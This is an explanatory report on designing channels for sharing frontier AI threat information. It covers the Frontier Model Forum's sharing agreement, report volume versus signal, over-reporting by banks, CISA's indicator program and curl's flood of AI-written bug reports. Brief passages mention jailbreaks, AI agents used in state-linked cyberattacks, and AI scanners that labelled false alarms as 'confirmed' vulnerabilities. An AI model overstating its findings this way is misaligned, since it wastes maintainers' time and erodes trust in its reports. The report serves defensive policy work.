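# Designing information-sharing channels for frontier AI threats so that important signals are not lost in volume

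## What is shared about frontier AI threats, and through which channels

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and each learns things about their dangers that competitors and governments would want to know. Its testers may find a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that may also work on a competitor's model. Its security staff may notice a hacking group using the model to prepare attacks. Its scientists may find that a new model could give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon.

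Some of these dangers are already real. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at several stages of cyberattacks, from reconnaissance to data theft. He added that relatively unskilled criminals were making money from AI-generated ransomware. He drew on threat reports by Google and Anthropic, so lawmakers could learn of these attacks partly because the two companies had chosen to publish what they saw.

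Developers, governments and outside researchers have been building channels for warnings about frontier AI threats. A channel is an arrangement for passing on reports, with defined senders, recipients, content and rules of use. Some channels are voluntary agreements among competitors, and others are required by law. A channel is useful only if the reports that matter reach someone who can act on them.

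### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, three terms that people who work on these channels often treat as interchangeable. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which leading AI developers share threat information.

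The FMF defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is mostly voluntary, and no particular event triggers it. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. A law, regulation or order usually requires the notice, though a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an identified incident. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, and they may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies.

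When a developer's testers find a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused, telling other developers about it is information sharing. If an attacker later uses it to cause harm above a legal threshold, the developer must notify the authority, which is incident reporting. Closing the attacker's accounts and repairing the safeguard are incident response, which may well begin before the developer notifies the authority.

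| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security across the industry | Containment and repair |
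| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The FMF gives practical reasons for keeping these separate. If a contribution to a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will contribute less. If companies must report an incident's root cause before they have had time to find it, the authority will receive rushed and unreliable reports. And a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the staff or procedures to respond.

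Software security offers an example of that last problem. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, spoke at the same House hearing as Meserole. He said that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find 1,500 software vulnerabilities, which it had disclosed, and that only 6% of them had a fix, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Mythos just two months before the hearing, so more fixes may have followed, but up to then vulnerabilities had been reported faster than they were fixed.

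The line between sharing and reporting matters most for precursors, which are near misses or weak early signs that fall below the threshold of a reportable incident. The FMF argues that voluntary channels suit precursors better, because a mandatory rule broad enough to cover them could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. It also wants the people who will have to file reports to help define a reportable incident. The FMF's members are among the companies that a broad reporting law would bind, though Meserole noted in his testimony that the FMF has a policy against lobbying. The argument may be right, but the FMF provides no data on how companies behave under broad and narrow rules.

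### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Google's launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it the task of establishing "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders." Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* list. According to the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), membership is open only to companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety and intend to contribute. The report puts the FMF's operating revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $3 million, which is small compared with its members' budgets.

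All six companies signed the sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the companies' experts and lawyers defined what members could share and set up legal protections. The FMF also tried out sharing on a small scale by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

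Competitors that exchange information risk violating antitrust law, and a detailed account of a model's flaw may reveal trade secrets. The FMF built what it calls legal and technical architecture so that members can share information confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust rules. Some legal doubt evidently remains, since Meserole was still asking in June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to a government agency.

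Members may share information that falls into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** compromise the safety, security or intended functioning of a frontier model. A jailbreak is an example.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. An example is information about a group that may be planning such an attempt.
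- **Capabilities of concern** are things a frontier model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop a chemical or biological weapon.

The FMF deliberately kept this scope narrow, reasoning that a few well-defined categories bring together teams working on the same problems. The agreement therefore excludes ordinary product faults, biased outputs and most consumer harms unless they bear on one of the three categories.

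The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The FMF lists nine permitted uses, and a recipient may not go beyond them:

- threat detection and security
- safe development of models, for instance by training a model to close a known safety gap
- planning for incident response
- model evaluations
- safeguards against known methods of attack
- safety research
- internal guidance on safety, including policies and compliance procedures
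- systems that monitor for misuse or unauthorized access
- assessments of vulnerabilities in the recipient's own systems

Companies may use information shared through the FMF only for safety or security. A company that learns of a competitor's weakness this way may not use it for marketing or to improve its own model's general capabilities. Without a rule like this, disclosure would be riskiest for the companies with the most to disclose.

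Safety and commercial interest are not always easy to separate, however. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is often legitimate. But the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the FMF to exchange information on Chinese competitors that distilled their models in breach of the terms of service. Distilled copies can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and cheap copies also take away customers. US officials have estimated that the copying costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to a person familiar with their findings. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The confirmation is evidence that information does pass through the FMF, though on a subject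 where the companies had a financial reason to cooperate anyway.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gave its fullest account of results in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. By then, members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The resources cover cyber and biological risks and include documents on how models should respond and datasets for evaluating them.

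In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms," but did not name any of the improvements or the firms that made them.

All of this is the FMF's account of its own program. The annual report, the February update, the May brief and Meserole's testimony give no count of items shared or of items that led a recipient to change anything. They also don't show whether one company supplied most of the items. The publications list, whose newest entry dates from the end of July 2026, includes no later progress update on the exchange.

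Some of the secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, and the FMF intends to keep some of its tools within trusted circles for that reason. But publishing totals would not help an attacker. The most informative figure would be the share of reports that led a recipient to fix or change something, since a large number of reports could also mean that members were sending each other everything they had.

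The exchange is also much narrower than the founders' 2023 mandate, which covered companies, governments and other stakeholders. So far the agreement covers six companies. In February the FMF planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### Other channels

Several other kinds of channel carry warnings about frontier AI or could be adapted to carry them. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets its members in an industry exchange security warnings, and the United States plans one for AI. Government clearinghouses, such as Gold Eagle, take in reports from many senders and pass them to the organizations that need them. Some laws require developers to report qualifying incidents to an authority. Outside researchers who find a flaw in a model can disclose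 it privately to the developer, which then has time to fix it before the details become public. Public incident databases collect accounts of AI failures and harms.

Many developers also have voluntary two-way arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The Frontier Model Forum stated in slides presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

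More channels are planned. In August 2026, members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quoted Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expected near misses to be the most valuable part because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. In a French-led declaration, several countries and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised more information sharing and early warning of serious incidents, Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The declaration is not binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that it would achieve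 nothing without regulators to follow it up.

Meserole advised Congress against creating entirely new channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. He also urged that channels focus on "signal rather than volume." A signal is a report that, alone or together with others, should change what its recipient does. Noise consists of reports that take up a recipient's attention without bearing on any decision the recipient can make. A report is actionable if it is specific, credible and timely enough for its recipient to act on, and the recipient has the means to do so. The same report can be a signal to one recipient and noise to another. For example, details of a jailbreak may be urgent for the engineers who maintain a model's safeguards but useless to the operator of a water plant.

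According to the Frontier Model Forum, vague mandates lead to both over-sharing and under-sharing. In over-sharing, participants receive many low-value reports without context, priority or clear relevance to their decisions. In under-sharing, information does not reach the people who most need it, because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it or acting on it. A channel can have both problems at once if its members send one another hundreds of minor jailbreaks while a company with a warning about a dangerous capability does not know whom to tell.

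## Why more reports can carry less information

Every organization that receives warnings has a limited number of people to read them. If reports increase faster than staff, some go unread, possibly including important ones. The risk depends on the base rate (the share of incoming reports that are serious) and on reading capacity (how many reports the staff can study properly in a given time).

### Base rates and reading capacity

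Suppose a government office opens a channel for warnings about AI. It accepts anything that might concern safety and receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 10 are serious. A software filter screens every report first, catching 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest.

In an average month, the filter flags 9 of the 10 serious reports and about 200 (2%) of the other 9,990. The staff have time to read 50 of these roughly 209 flagged reports. If they pick at random, they read about a quarter of the flagged reports and find about 2 of the 9 serious ones.

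Now suppose the office accepts only a few defined categories of report. It receives 500 reports a month, and 8 of them are serious, because 2 of the original 10 fall outside the categories. The same filter flags about 7 of the serious reports and about 10 others. The staff read all 17, so they find about 7 serious reports.

| | Broad channel | Narrow channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 10,000 | 500 |
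| Serious reports | 10 | 8 |
| Serious reports flagged | 9 | about 7 |
| Other reports flagged | about 200 | about 10 |
| Serious reports found if staff can read 50 | about 2 | about 7 |
| Serious reports found if staff can read 209 | 9 | about 7 |

Even if a filter wrongly flags only 2% of harmless reports, about 96% of the reports it flags in the broad channel are harmless. Harmless reports outnumber serious ones by about 1,000 to 1, so 2% of them is still far more than the 9 serious reports.

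The same calculation works for any channel. Let N be the number of reports, s the number of serious ones, t the share of serious reports that the filter catches, f the share of other reports that it wrongly flags, and C the number of reports the staff can read. The filter then flags

F = ts + f(N − s)

reports. If C is at least F, the staff find ts serious reports. Otherwise they find ts × C/F on average.

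With these numbers, the narrow channel helps the staff find more serious reports only if they can read fewer than about 167 reports a month. At 209, they can read everything the filter flags in the broad channel and find 9 serious reports, about 2 more than they could find through the narrow channel.

The office could also improve the filter. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless reports instead of 2%, it would flag about 49 reports in total, and the original staff could read them all. Catching more of the serious reports would help much less. A filter that caught all 10 but still wrongly flagged 2% of harmless reports would raise the number that staff find only from about 2.2 to 2.4.

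Labeling reports by category also helps. Suppose the 10,000 reports include the narrow channel's 500, each labeled with its category. The staff could first read the 17 flagged reports in those categories, then read 33 of the others. They would find about 7.5 serious reports a month, slightly more than in the narrow channel. Extra reports do harm when the recipient can neither read them all nor easily tell which ones to set aside.

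All of this assumes that staff recognize a serious report when they read it, that every report takes equally long, and that people send the same reports whatever the rules. The last assumption is probably the least realistic.

### Why banks report too much

US banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996. A bank files one when it considers a transaction suspicious, for instance when a customer makes several deposits just below the $10,000 at which cash reporting becomes automatic. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which forwards them to investigators. A bank can be fined for failing to report, as AmSouth Bank was for $50 million, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

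Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built an economic model of what banks do under these rules. It follows a single transaction through five steps:

1. The transaction is either legal or money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. It can say that the transaction is suspicious, but it cannot convey how suspicious.
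4. The government sees whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate. More effort makes it likelier to learn the truth but costs more.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank filed no report, the bank pays a fine.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 18% of transactions give a high signal, and half of those are laundering. Only about 1.2% of transactions with a low signal are laundering. If the bank reports only the high signals, a report raises the chance of laundering from 10% to 50%, so the government knows which transactions to focus on. If it uncovers the truth for 82% of the reported transactions and 2% of the unreported ones, it catches about 74% of all laundering.

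Suppose also that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $100 and filing a report costs another $100. After a low signal, the bank must compare the cost of filing with the fine it risks by staying silent. It files if

c < β × I × F,

where c is the cost of filing, β the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, I the chance that the government investigates an unreported transaction successfully, and F the fine. Here β is about 1.2% and I is 2%, so the bank files on everything once the fine exceeds about $410,000.

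At that point a report carries no information, because a reported transaction has a 10% chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random. The government's best response is to investigate all transactions equally, which catches about 16% of laundering, the same share it would catch if the bank reported nothing.

Fines can also be too low. If the fine is below about $66,000, the bank in this example does better by not monitoring and occasionally paying it. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the curve on which tax revenue falls once rates are too high.

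He draws some unusual advice from the model. Governments should lower excessive fines, or promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines. They could also charge a fee for each report, so that a bank files only when its suspicion is strong enough to justify the fee. Fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators then look harder and are more likely to catch a bank that stays silent.

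The US figures Takáts collected fit the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious."

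But these are national totals over a short period. The prosecution figures stop in 2003 and count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense, so they might omit a drug trafficker convicted with the help of a report. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to check for a secret activity. He calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

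Evidence from Italy partly contradicts the idea that more reporting means less useful reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on inspections and report quality to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

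The two findings are compatible if the Italian banks had been under too little pressure before the inspections, because in Takáts's model more pressure improves reporting up to a point. Inspectors can also criticize a bank for careless reports, whereas fines for silence apply only when a bank fails to report.

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents could create the same incentive. If a developer is penalized for failing to report an incident but not for filing a needless report, its lawyers will probably advise it to report whenever they are unsure. A vague definition of an incident would make them unsure more often. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that they obscure the ones that require action.

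### When sending costs almost nothing

Voluntary channels usually have no penalty for not reporting, so nobody has to report defensively. They can still fill up, because an electronic report takes very little effort to send.

Suppose one company starts forwarding another 1,000 harmless reports a month to the broad channel in the first example. The filter flags about 20 of them, and staff find about 2.0 serious reports instead of about 2.2. The company doesn't bear that loss and probably never learns of it. Economists call this information congestion. It resembles road congestion, where each extra driver slows everyone else.

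Timothy Van Zandt in 2004, and Simon Anderson and André de Palma in 2009, modelled senders who compete for recipients' limited attention. When sending is too cheap, low-value messages crowd out better ones. A small charge per message drives away the senders who expect to gain least from sending. The remaining senders can be better off even after paying, because recipients read more of their messages.

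Takáts defends reporting fees because each report dilutes the value of all the others. He suggests returning the money to the banks as a group, which would keep the incentive to limit reports without burdening the industry. An AI channel could require effort instead of money, for example by asking senders to reproduce a jailbreak before they report it. But a fee or an effort requirement also discourages senders who are unsure about a weak but important early sign.

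### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing, a large program that makes sharing easy by having computers at agencies and companies exchange cyber threat indicators automatically. An indicator might be an internet address that an attacker uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Participation is free and voluntary.

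The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, audits the program regularly. The table gives the yearly figures from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
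| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume of indicators more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that, according to participants, most indicators lacked enough context to help anyone decide what to do. A recipient might see an address without learning why it was dangerous or whether the threat was still current. Some indicators were false alarms, including addresses known to be harmless, and blocking them could cut off legitimate traffic.

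Some federal agencies could filter out the weaker indicators themselves, so the feed was more useful to them than to participants that lacked the expertise or tools to do so. The auditors also found that CISA could not verify its count of indicators and had cut two contractor positions that supported the program.

This evidence is weaker than the totals suggest because the auditors got feedback from only eight participants. The later fall in participation isn't clear proof of overload either. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that auditors in 2024 attributed the fall partly to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data. Noise may have contributed, but the audits don't measure how much.

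The remaining participants whom auditors interviewed for the 2025 report were more positive, calling the program useful and effective. But the auditors had contacted 135 participants and heard back from only 10, all private organizations, and participants who ignored the feed had little reason to respond.

The yearly totals depend heavily on a few contributors. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, and the total fell by more than 90%. In 2024 one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. DHS OIG warned against relying so much on one partner. The fall and recovery in the totals mostly reflected which large contributor was connected, so an official who judged the program by them would have been misled.

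### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation, combines a penalty for not reporting with automated reporting. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs it and passes reports on to police. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The law penalizes platforms that knowingly fail to report, but not those that report too much. Many platforms find the material by automatically matching files against lists of known images.

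The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the tipline in 2024 and found that police had more reports than they could investigate. Officers often couldn't tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports may look alike even though one concerns an old image someone forwarded as a tasteless joke and the other concerns a person currently abusing a child. Platforms also left out details that would have helped officers choose which reports to investigate.

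In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC a large batch of AI-related reports about material it had reportedly found in data collected to train AI models. NCMEC reportedly could not act on them, and police had nothing to investigate, because the reports did not show where the material had come from. Removing such material from training data is worthwhile, but the reports made the yearly total of AI-related reports a poor guide to how often people were using AI to create abuse images.

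### AI-written bug reports and curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A small team of maintainers handles reports of security flaws, and some members have only a few hours a week for the project.

Until early 2026, the curl project paid a reward, or bug bounty, for confirmed vulnerabilities. People began to use AI to write reports of flaws that didn't exist. The sender needed only a prompt and a few minutes, but three or four team members each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a single false one could take up more than a working day of their combined time.

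Stenberg tried several ways to make senders more careful, according to a report by LWN, a Linux and open-source news site, on a talk he gave in early 2026. He asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. He also said that senders labelled every report critical, which suggests that a severity label is of little use when senders choose it themselves and benefit from a high one.

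The project closed the bounty at the end of January. Reports declined, but curl had changed reporting platforms at the same time, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 said it was too early to draw conclusions. The new inbox was already receiving some AI-written junk. On March 1 curl returned to its old platform, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports then became much better. Asked on social media what he had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). That makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the end of the bounty.

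Better reports did not reduce the workload. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

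The curl team must verify each report's claim and judge its importance. A real flaw also needs a patch and a published explanation, and someone has to work out when it entered the code. A higher share of real findings can therefore increase the team's load, unlike in the invented example, where reading was the only limit on the staff.

Most reports still turned out not to be vulnerabilities. In one week in April the team received seven and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026. Several recent reports were about ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Such reports can improve the software, but they don't need a security team's urgent attention.

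Until May, every vulnerability found in curl in recent years had been low or medium severity, and the last one rated high was from October 2023. A tired team might reasonably have decided to leave new reports for later. Then curl received a report of what *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) calls "a rather significant flaw." The project brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to October 14, to fix it along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities. If curl had closed the channel to deal with the overload, it might have learned of that flaw later, or only after an attacker had used it.

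### When a large volume helps

Large numbers of reports can reveal a trend that no single report shows. Suppose a channel normally receives 5 reports a month of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the underlying rate rises by a fifth. Nobody would notice a change from 5 to 6, since chance typically moves a count of that size up or down by about 2. If the channel normally receives 500, a rise to 600 stands out, because chance moves that count by only about 22. This assumes that the reports are independent. Aviation and nuclear regulators collect minor reports partly to see such patterns.

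Many small pieces of evidence can also add up to one finding. In the SolarWinds case, attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. A single file fingerprint would have been of little use to most recipients, but DHS OIG credits shared indicators with leading CISA and a military cyber unit to analyze the malware and trace its origins.

Counts mislead, however, when the senders or their tools change. The number of shared indicators fell in 2022 because one agency left, and reports to curl doubled because AI tools improved. Nobody can tell from these counts whether attacks became more common or curl's code got worse. To interpret a trend, the recipient has to know who is reporting and how they find what they report, and count duplicates only once.

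Machines are also making it easier to search and read. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025, the curl team worked through 809 possible problems that two AI scanners had found. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems, which the team fixed. Over eight to ten months, AI scanners prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The scans were useful even though most of their findings led to no fix.

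People still had to check the results. When someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and concluded that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Another scanner reported 45 findings, of which the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). One finding had the facts backwards, and applying its proposed fix automatically would have created the vulnerability it described.

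Machine reading therefore helps most with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as removing duplicates or counting reports by type. The US clearinghouse Gold Eagle is meant to use it at scale for software vulnerabilities found by AI. But if a machine passes on more real vulnerabilities than engineers can fix, the backlog moves from the people reading reports to the engineers.

A broad channel works better when its recipient can read everything the filter flags, or can recognize and set aside the less important reports with little effort. It also suits a recipient who mainly wants to count and compare reports, since that requires little reading. Records of known jailbreak types are good candidates because a computer can group them and a person only has to look at unusual changes.

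A narrow channel is better when every report needs review by scarce experts and its importance isn't clear before that review. For example, few people can check a claim that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and wrongly accepting or dismissing it has serious consequences. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that institutions build response staff in proportion to the volume and severity of the incidents they expect. An institution that can't hire those people could start with a narrow channel and widen it as its capacity grows.

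## What makes a report actionable

Even a low-volume channel wastes its recipients' time if they can't act on its reports. Whether a report is actionable depends on who receives it. The recipient must face a decision to which the report is relevant, and must have the authority to make that decision, the means to carry it out and enough time for it to matter.

Suppose a developer's testers find that its new model can help attackers break into a type of controller that water plants use. The developer can strengthen the model's safeguards before release, and other developers can test their own models for the same ability. A water company can take its controllers off the internet if the warning reaches a manager with the authority to order it. A ministry with no power over AI companies or water plants can do little but pass the warning on. If attacks are likely within weeks and the controller's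 manufacturer needs three months to produce a fix, the warning comes too late for the manufacturer to prevent the first attacks, but the water company can still act.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a study for security incident response teams on what makes information actionable. CERT Polska's *ENISA publishes report on actionable information* (2015) describes information as actionable when it can be a basis for decisions that prevent or eliminate threats. ENISA lists five properties that make it so: relevance, timeliness, accuracy, completeness and ingestibility (how easily the recipient's software can process it).

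Most of these properties depend on the recipient too. For example, a report is complete if it fills the gaps in what the recipient already knows. The list doesn't include the recipient's authority and means to act, perhaps because ENISA was writing mainly for national and governmental response teams, whose job is to respond. In a channel that connects competing developers, researchers and government agencies, some recipients may not be able to respond.

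### Accuracy, severity and novelty

A report can be accurate without being actionable. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) gives the example of Google's public DNS service, which helps computers find websites. Malicious software uses it, so a report linking the service's address to an attack can be accurate, but a company that blocked the address would also disrupt harmless programs. The same problem arises with content delivery networks, which host hundreds of thousands of sites on shared addresses. One paid feed of malware addresses included 3,489 from large content delivery networks, about 1.6% of the addresses it added during the study.

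The severity of a threat doesn't determine whether a report about it is actionable. A hospital's security team can't do anything with a warning that future models may escape human control, even though that danger is extremely severe. The team can act on a report of a minor flaw in the hospital's chatbot, which may take five minutes to fix.

A report can be actionable without being new. A second report of the same danger can give a recipient enough confidence to act on the first, or may reach someone who missed it. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a community that shared warnings about malicious web domains. Existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the coalition's overall blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic, so the coalition added more new information on its special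 subject. The domains already detected could still help a recipient without access to those systems.

### When a report should change a decision

Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a flaw that would cause a loss of 100 if attackers used it. A fix costs 2 and would avert the whole loss. The fix is worthwhile if

p × 100 > 2,

where p is the probability that attackers will use the flaw if the developer leaves it alone. The developer should therefore act if p is above 2%. If a fix costs C and averts only a share e of a loss L, the threshold is C / (e × L).

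The developer starts with a probability of 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. It then receives a report that is three times as likely to arrive if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the report triples the odds, which raises the probability to about 1.5%. The developer still has no reason to pay for the fix. A second report of the same strength, from an independent source, triples the odds again and raises the probability to about 4.3%.

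| Independent reports | Odds | Probability | Expected loss averted by the fix | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 3 to 199 | 1.5% | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 9 to 199 | 4.3% | 4.3 | Yes |

A report that is useless alone can therefore matter when someone combines it with another. If two developers whose systems have the same flaw each receive one of the reports, they will fix it only if they pool them. But the reports must be independent. If both repeat the same blog post, the odds stay at 3 to 199, so a channel has to record where each report's evidence came from.

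If the developer acts on a 4.3% probability, most of its fixes will be unnecessary. Suppose it has 1,000 suspected flaws of this kind, of which 5 are real dangers, and two sources that each report 60% of the real dangers and 20% of the others. About 42 of the flaws will be reported by both sources, and on average 1.8 of those are real. Fixing all 42 costs about 83 and averts losses of about 180, so the developer gains overall even though about 40 of the fixes prevent nothing.

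The threshold differs between recipients. A developer that could fix the flaw for 1.5 instead of 2 would need a probability above 1.5% to act, and the first report would leave the probability close to that threshold. If the fix cost 1, the developer should act on the first report alone.

A cheap test can also make a single report useful. Suppose an engineer can find out for certain, at a cost of 1, whether the danger is real. If it is, the developer spends 2 on a fix and avoids a loss of 100, a gain of 98. At the starting probability of 0.5%, the test's expected gain is 0.49, less than its cost. After one report, the expected gain rises to about 1.46, so the developer should test. This is a good reason to send material that lets recipients reproduce a finding, because it makes the test cheaper and so makes weaker reports worth following up.

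A report can also be actionable by lowering the probability. If the developer had started at 3%, it would have been planning to fix the flaw. A credible report that cut the odds to a third would bring the probability down to about 1%, and the developer could skip the fix. A channel that accepts only warnings will miss reports like this.

Recipients rarely know these probabilities, and losses from a biological attack are much harder to estimate than the cost of a week of an engineer's time. But recipients can often estimate how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it might prevent, and tell whether one more report would change their plans.

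### What a usable report contains

A sender usually can't know every recipient's threshold for acting, so the report has to contain what recipients need to decide for themselves. The table uses an invented jailbreak as an example.

| Part of the report | What the recipient can decide with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Whether the report concerns its own products | Two versions of one model; a third version resisted |
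| Evidence or a reproducible artifact | Whether the claim is true | Records of 50 attempts, of which 31 worked |
| Confidence | How much weight to give the claim | High, because a second tester got similar results |
| Severity | How soon to act | Modest help for an attacker who is already skilled |
| Suggested mitigation | What to do | A filter update that stopped 29 of the 31 |
| Intended recipient | Who should handle it | Safeguards teams at developers of similar models |
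| Permitted use | What it may do with the information | Testing and improving safeguards |
| Handling marking | Whom else it may tell | Staff of the recipient's own organization |

Confidence and severity belong in separate fields. A 50% chance of losing 20 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 both have an expected loss of 10. A single rating of "medium risk" would hide the difference, but the recipient might want to fix the likely problem immediately and test whether the unlikely one is real before fixing it. Existing scales for jailbreak severity can help senders fill in the severity field.

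A sender that knows of no mitigation should still send the report, since the recipient may find one. The sender should say that it knows of none, so that nobody mistakes the empty field for an oversight.

In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary guide to reports of this kind, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA works with companies and other governments through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists shaped the playbook in two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

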